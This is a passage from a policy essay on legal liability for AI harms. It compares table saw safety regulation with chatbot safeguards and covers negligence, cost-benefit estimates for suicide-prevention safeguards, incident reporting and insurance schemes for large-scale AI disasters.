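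Saw injuries are accidents, so the lessons about guards apply well to accidental AI harm, such as bad medical advice, but poorly to fraud or hacking, because the user will try to remove whatever prevents the harm.

Courts are more lenient with a maker when the user is a criminal. For example, they seldom hold gun sellers strictly liable for shootings. Ramakrishnan asks what should happen if a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer held liable, and few would want it for a program that sends email so efficiently that a criminal uses it to spread malware. But courts sometimes impose a duty when the danger is extreme. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that a laboratory holding anthrax had to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. That case is closer to a model that can help build a biological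 weapon than anything in the table saw record.

### Tests, sellers and safety technology

The CPSC's rubber-block test covered one hazard, whereas a general-purpose model poses different hazards in each of its uses. The comparison holds for narrow questions, such as whether a talking toy tells children where to find matches. A laboratory could test for that because the maker controls what the toy is for.

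Judging a model also means judging how its developer behaved. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, jurors consider the cost and drawbacks of an alternative design. That works for a missing saw brake, but less well when the complaint is that a developer tested too little or that its staff ignored signs of abuse, since no alternative design would have fixed either. Training finds a model's weights by trial and error, whereas an engineer designs a blade directly. Ramakrishnan worries that jurors told to look for a better design will overlook careless testing. A good lawyer could probably address this by also pleading negligence, which many states allow.

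The sellers of saws and big chatbots are easy to identify. The CPSC, for example, could count the 23 firms that supplied saws. Open-weight models are harder. If a business builds an agent on an open model that runs on a cloud company's computers, a court may have four or five possible sellers to consider. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability probably doesn't apply if a developer releases a model without a commercial motive, though negligence would. He warns against extending product liability to such releases, because everyone who distributes a defective product can be liable. A hobbyist who put a free model into a free app could then be liable for as much as the laboratory that trained it.

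AI has an advantage on the last comparison, control of the safety technology. Any developer can read how O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data, and no company holds a position like SawStop's over refusals or content filters. A rule requiring such safeguards would not hand one firm a monopoly, although its compliance costs could still favour large firms, as Howard feared. In AI, access and expertise are concentrated instead. CPSC staff could buy a SawStop and a Bosch and run their own tests, but outsiders need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, and Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the companies they test.

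### The saw's sum for a chatbot

The break-even calculation for table saws needed only a few figures. Flesh detection added $285 to the price of a bench saw, so it had to save about $5,800 per injury to break even. The average injury cost $80,650. It is easy to start a similar calculation for a chatbot.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025. If better crisis safeguards, including human reviewers, cost $1 per user a year, the total would be $500 million. Altman roughly estimated that 1,500 people a week die by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, which is 78,000 a year. The safeguards would cost about $6,400 for each of those deaths, close to the saw's figure. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, roughly what American agencies assume, the safeguards would pay for themselves by preventing 50 deaths a year, or one in 1,560.

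Nobody knows how often the conversations made any difference, so the case for the safeguards is weaker than it looks. Suppose ChatGPT's replies contributed to one in 100 of the deaths and the safeguards would prevent a tenth of those. The safeguards would then save 78 lives, which would justify their $500 million cost. If the replies contributed to only one in 1,000, the safeguards would save about eight lives, worth $80 million. The conversations may also keep some people alive, in which case ending them clumsily could lead to deaths.

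| What the sum needs | Table saws | Consumer chatbots | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | About 10 million saws, from estimates of sales and lifespan | Providers hold detailed records | Providers, with checks by a regulator |
| Injuries | A national sample of hospitals | No national count | Hospitals and coroners |
| Share the product caused | Nearly all, since the blade made the wound | Unknown | Researchers with access to chat logs |
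| Effect of the safeguard | Tests on a rubber block, and an assumed 90% | Unknown | Providers, by comparing groups of users |
| Cost, including lost usefulness | $338–$1,210 per bench saw | Unknown | Providers, with outside audits |

Hospitals are the obvious place to start collecting data on injuries involving AI, because the CPSC already collects injury reports from a sample of them. A nurse can see that a saw caused a wound, but would have to ask whether a chatbot contributed to an overdose. Follow-up interviews like those in the CPSC's 2017 saw survey could help. They should also include people who were not hurt, whom the saw researchers did not survey.

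Providers could run a more direct test by giving new safeguards to a random half of their users. If 78,000 deaths a year were split evenly, each half would have about 39,000, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 280 between them. Safeguards good enough to break even would prevent only about 25 deaths in one half. The experiment would reliably detect an effect only if the safeguards prevented something like 2 per cent of the deaths, or about 780 in one half, and it would need death records that providers don't have. A study of attempted suicides and emergency visits would be more useful because they are more common.

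Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the EU's duty to report serious incidents is valuable because it can alert regulators to dangers they don't know exist. It also warns that the duty depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. Such reports are good for spotting a new hazard but poor for measuring its rate, since a provider reports only the cases it hears about. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to find out, which would at least weaken the incentive not to look.

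Logue observes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that health insurers don't adjust customers' premiums based on which AI products they use. Insurers therefore have little reason to collect these figures, and customers get no discount for choosing a safer chatbot.

### Harms too large for the maker to pay

A saw injures one person at a time, and a toolmaker can pay for a lost finger. Some AI harms could be much larger. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI said in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Readers of Wentworth's essay argued over whether a strict rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the September 11 attacks. One valued each death at a life insurance payout of about $150,000, and another cited verdicts worth $25 million a death. For 3,000 deaths, the totals would be $450 million and $75 billion.

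A company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds its assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three levels of precaution. The last two columns below are derived from his figures, assuming the company must always pay as much as it can.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Precautions plus the company's own expected loss |
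|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive precautions are by far the best for society, since they cost $190 million more than the basic ones and remove $1.8 billion in expected harm. A company that considers only its own finances chooses the basic ones.

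Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a careful company might escape liability. On his own numbers, it helps only a little. If a jury would excuse a company that took the advanced precautions, the company would pay $50 million for them and nothing more, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise face. But if a jury would excuse only the comprehensive precautions, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, so it wouldn't take them. His example therefore supports his broader conclusion, that someone must be able to require the precautions in advance, better than it supports negligence. He also suggests making directors personally liable, which would add some pressure, though directors have even less money than companies.

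A company already facing a ruinous judgment could become more dangerous, because it would have little more to lose by releasing a rushed, risky product that might earn enough to save it.

Insurance works well for ordinary accidents. An insurer covering 10,000 table saws would expect about 49 blade injuries a year, and chance would rarely push that above 70, so it could charge a steady premium. If 10,000 people instead used one AI model with a 0.49 per cent chance each year of a flaw that injured all of them at once, the average would still be 49 injuries a year. But the insurer would owe about $800 million, at $80,650 per injury, about once every two centuries and nothing in other years. Users of a hosted model share its flaws, so their risks are much less independent than those of saw owners. There is also too little data on AI to estimate the chance of such a rare event, and Ball notes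 that insurers struggle to price anything new.

Logue thinks the remaining physical injuries from some AI products are separate enough from one another to insure. He proposes a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, with fixed payments, no need to prove fault and no state injury suits over the harms it covers. Wentworth also admires workers' compensation, because guards appeared on factory machines once employers had to pay for every injury. Such a scheme seems a good fit for household robots or exercise apps, but it would be a poor fit for a suicide involving a chatbot, because the hard question of what caused the death would still have to be settled.

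Ball suggests collective insurance for disasters, like the American nuclear industry's. Each reactor owner buys private insurance, all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that covers, and the law caps what the industry owes. A pool would give AI companies a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. It could also refuse to insure a model until its own inspectors had tested it, which no court can do. But a developer confident enough to release a dangerous model might also be willing to go without insurance, so the law would have to require insurance before release. Open-weight developers would be the hardest to include, because the pool would be insuring copies that no inspector could find.
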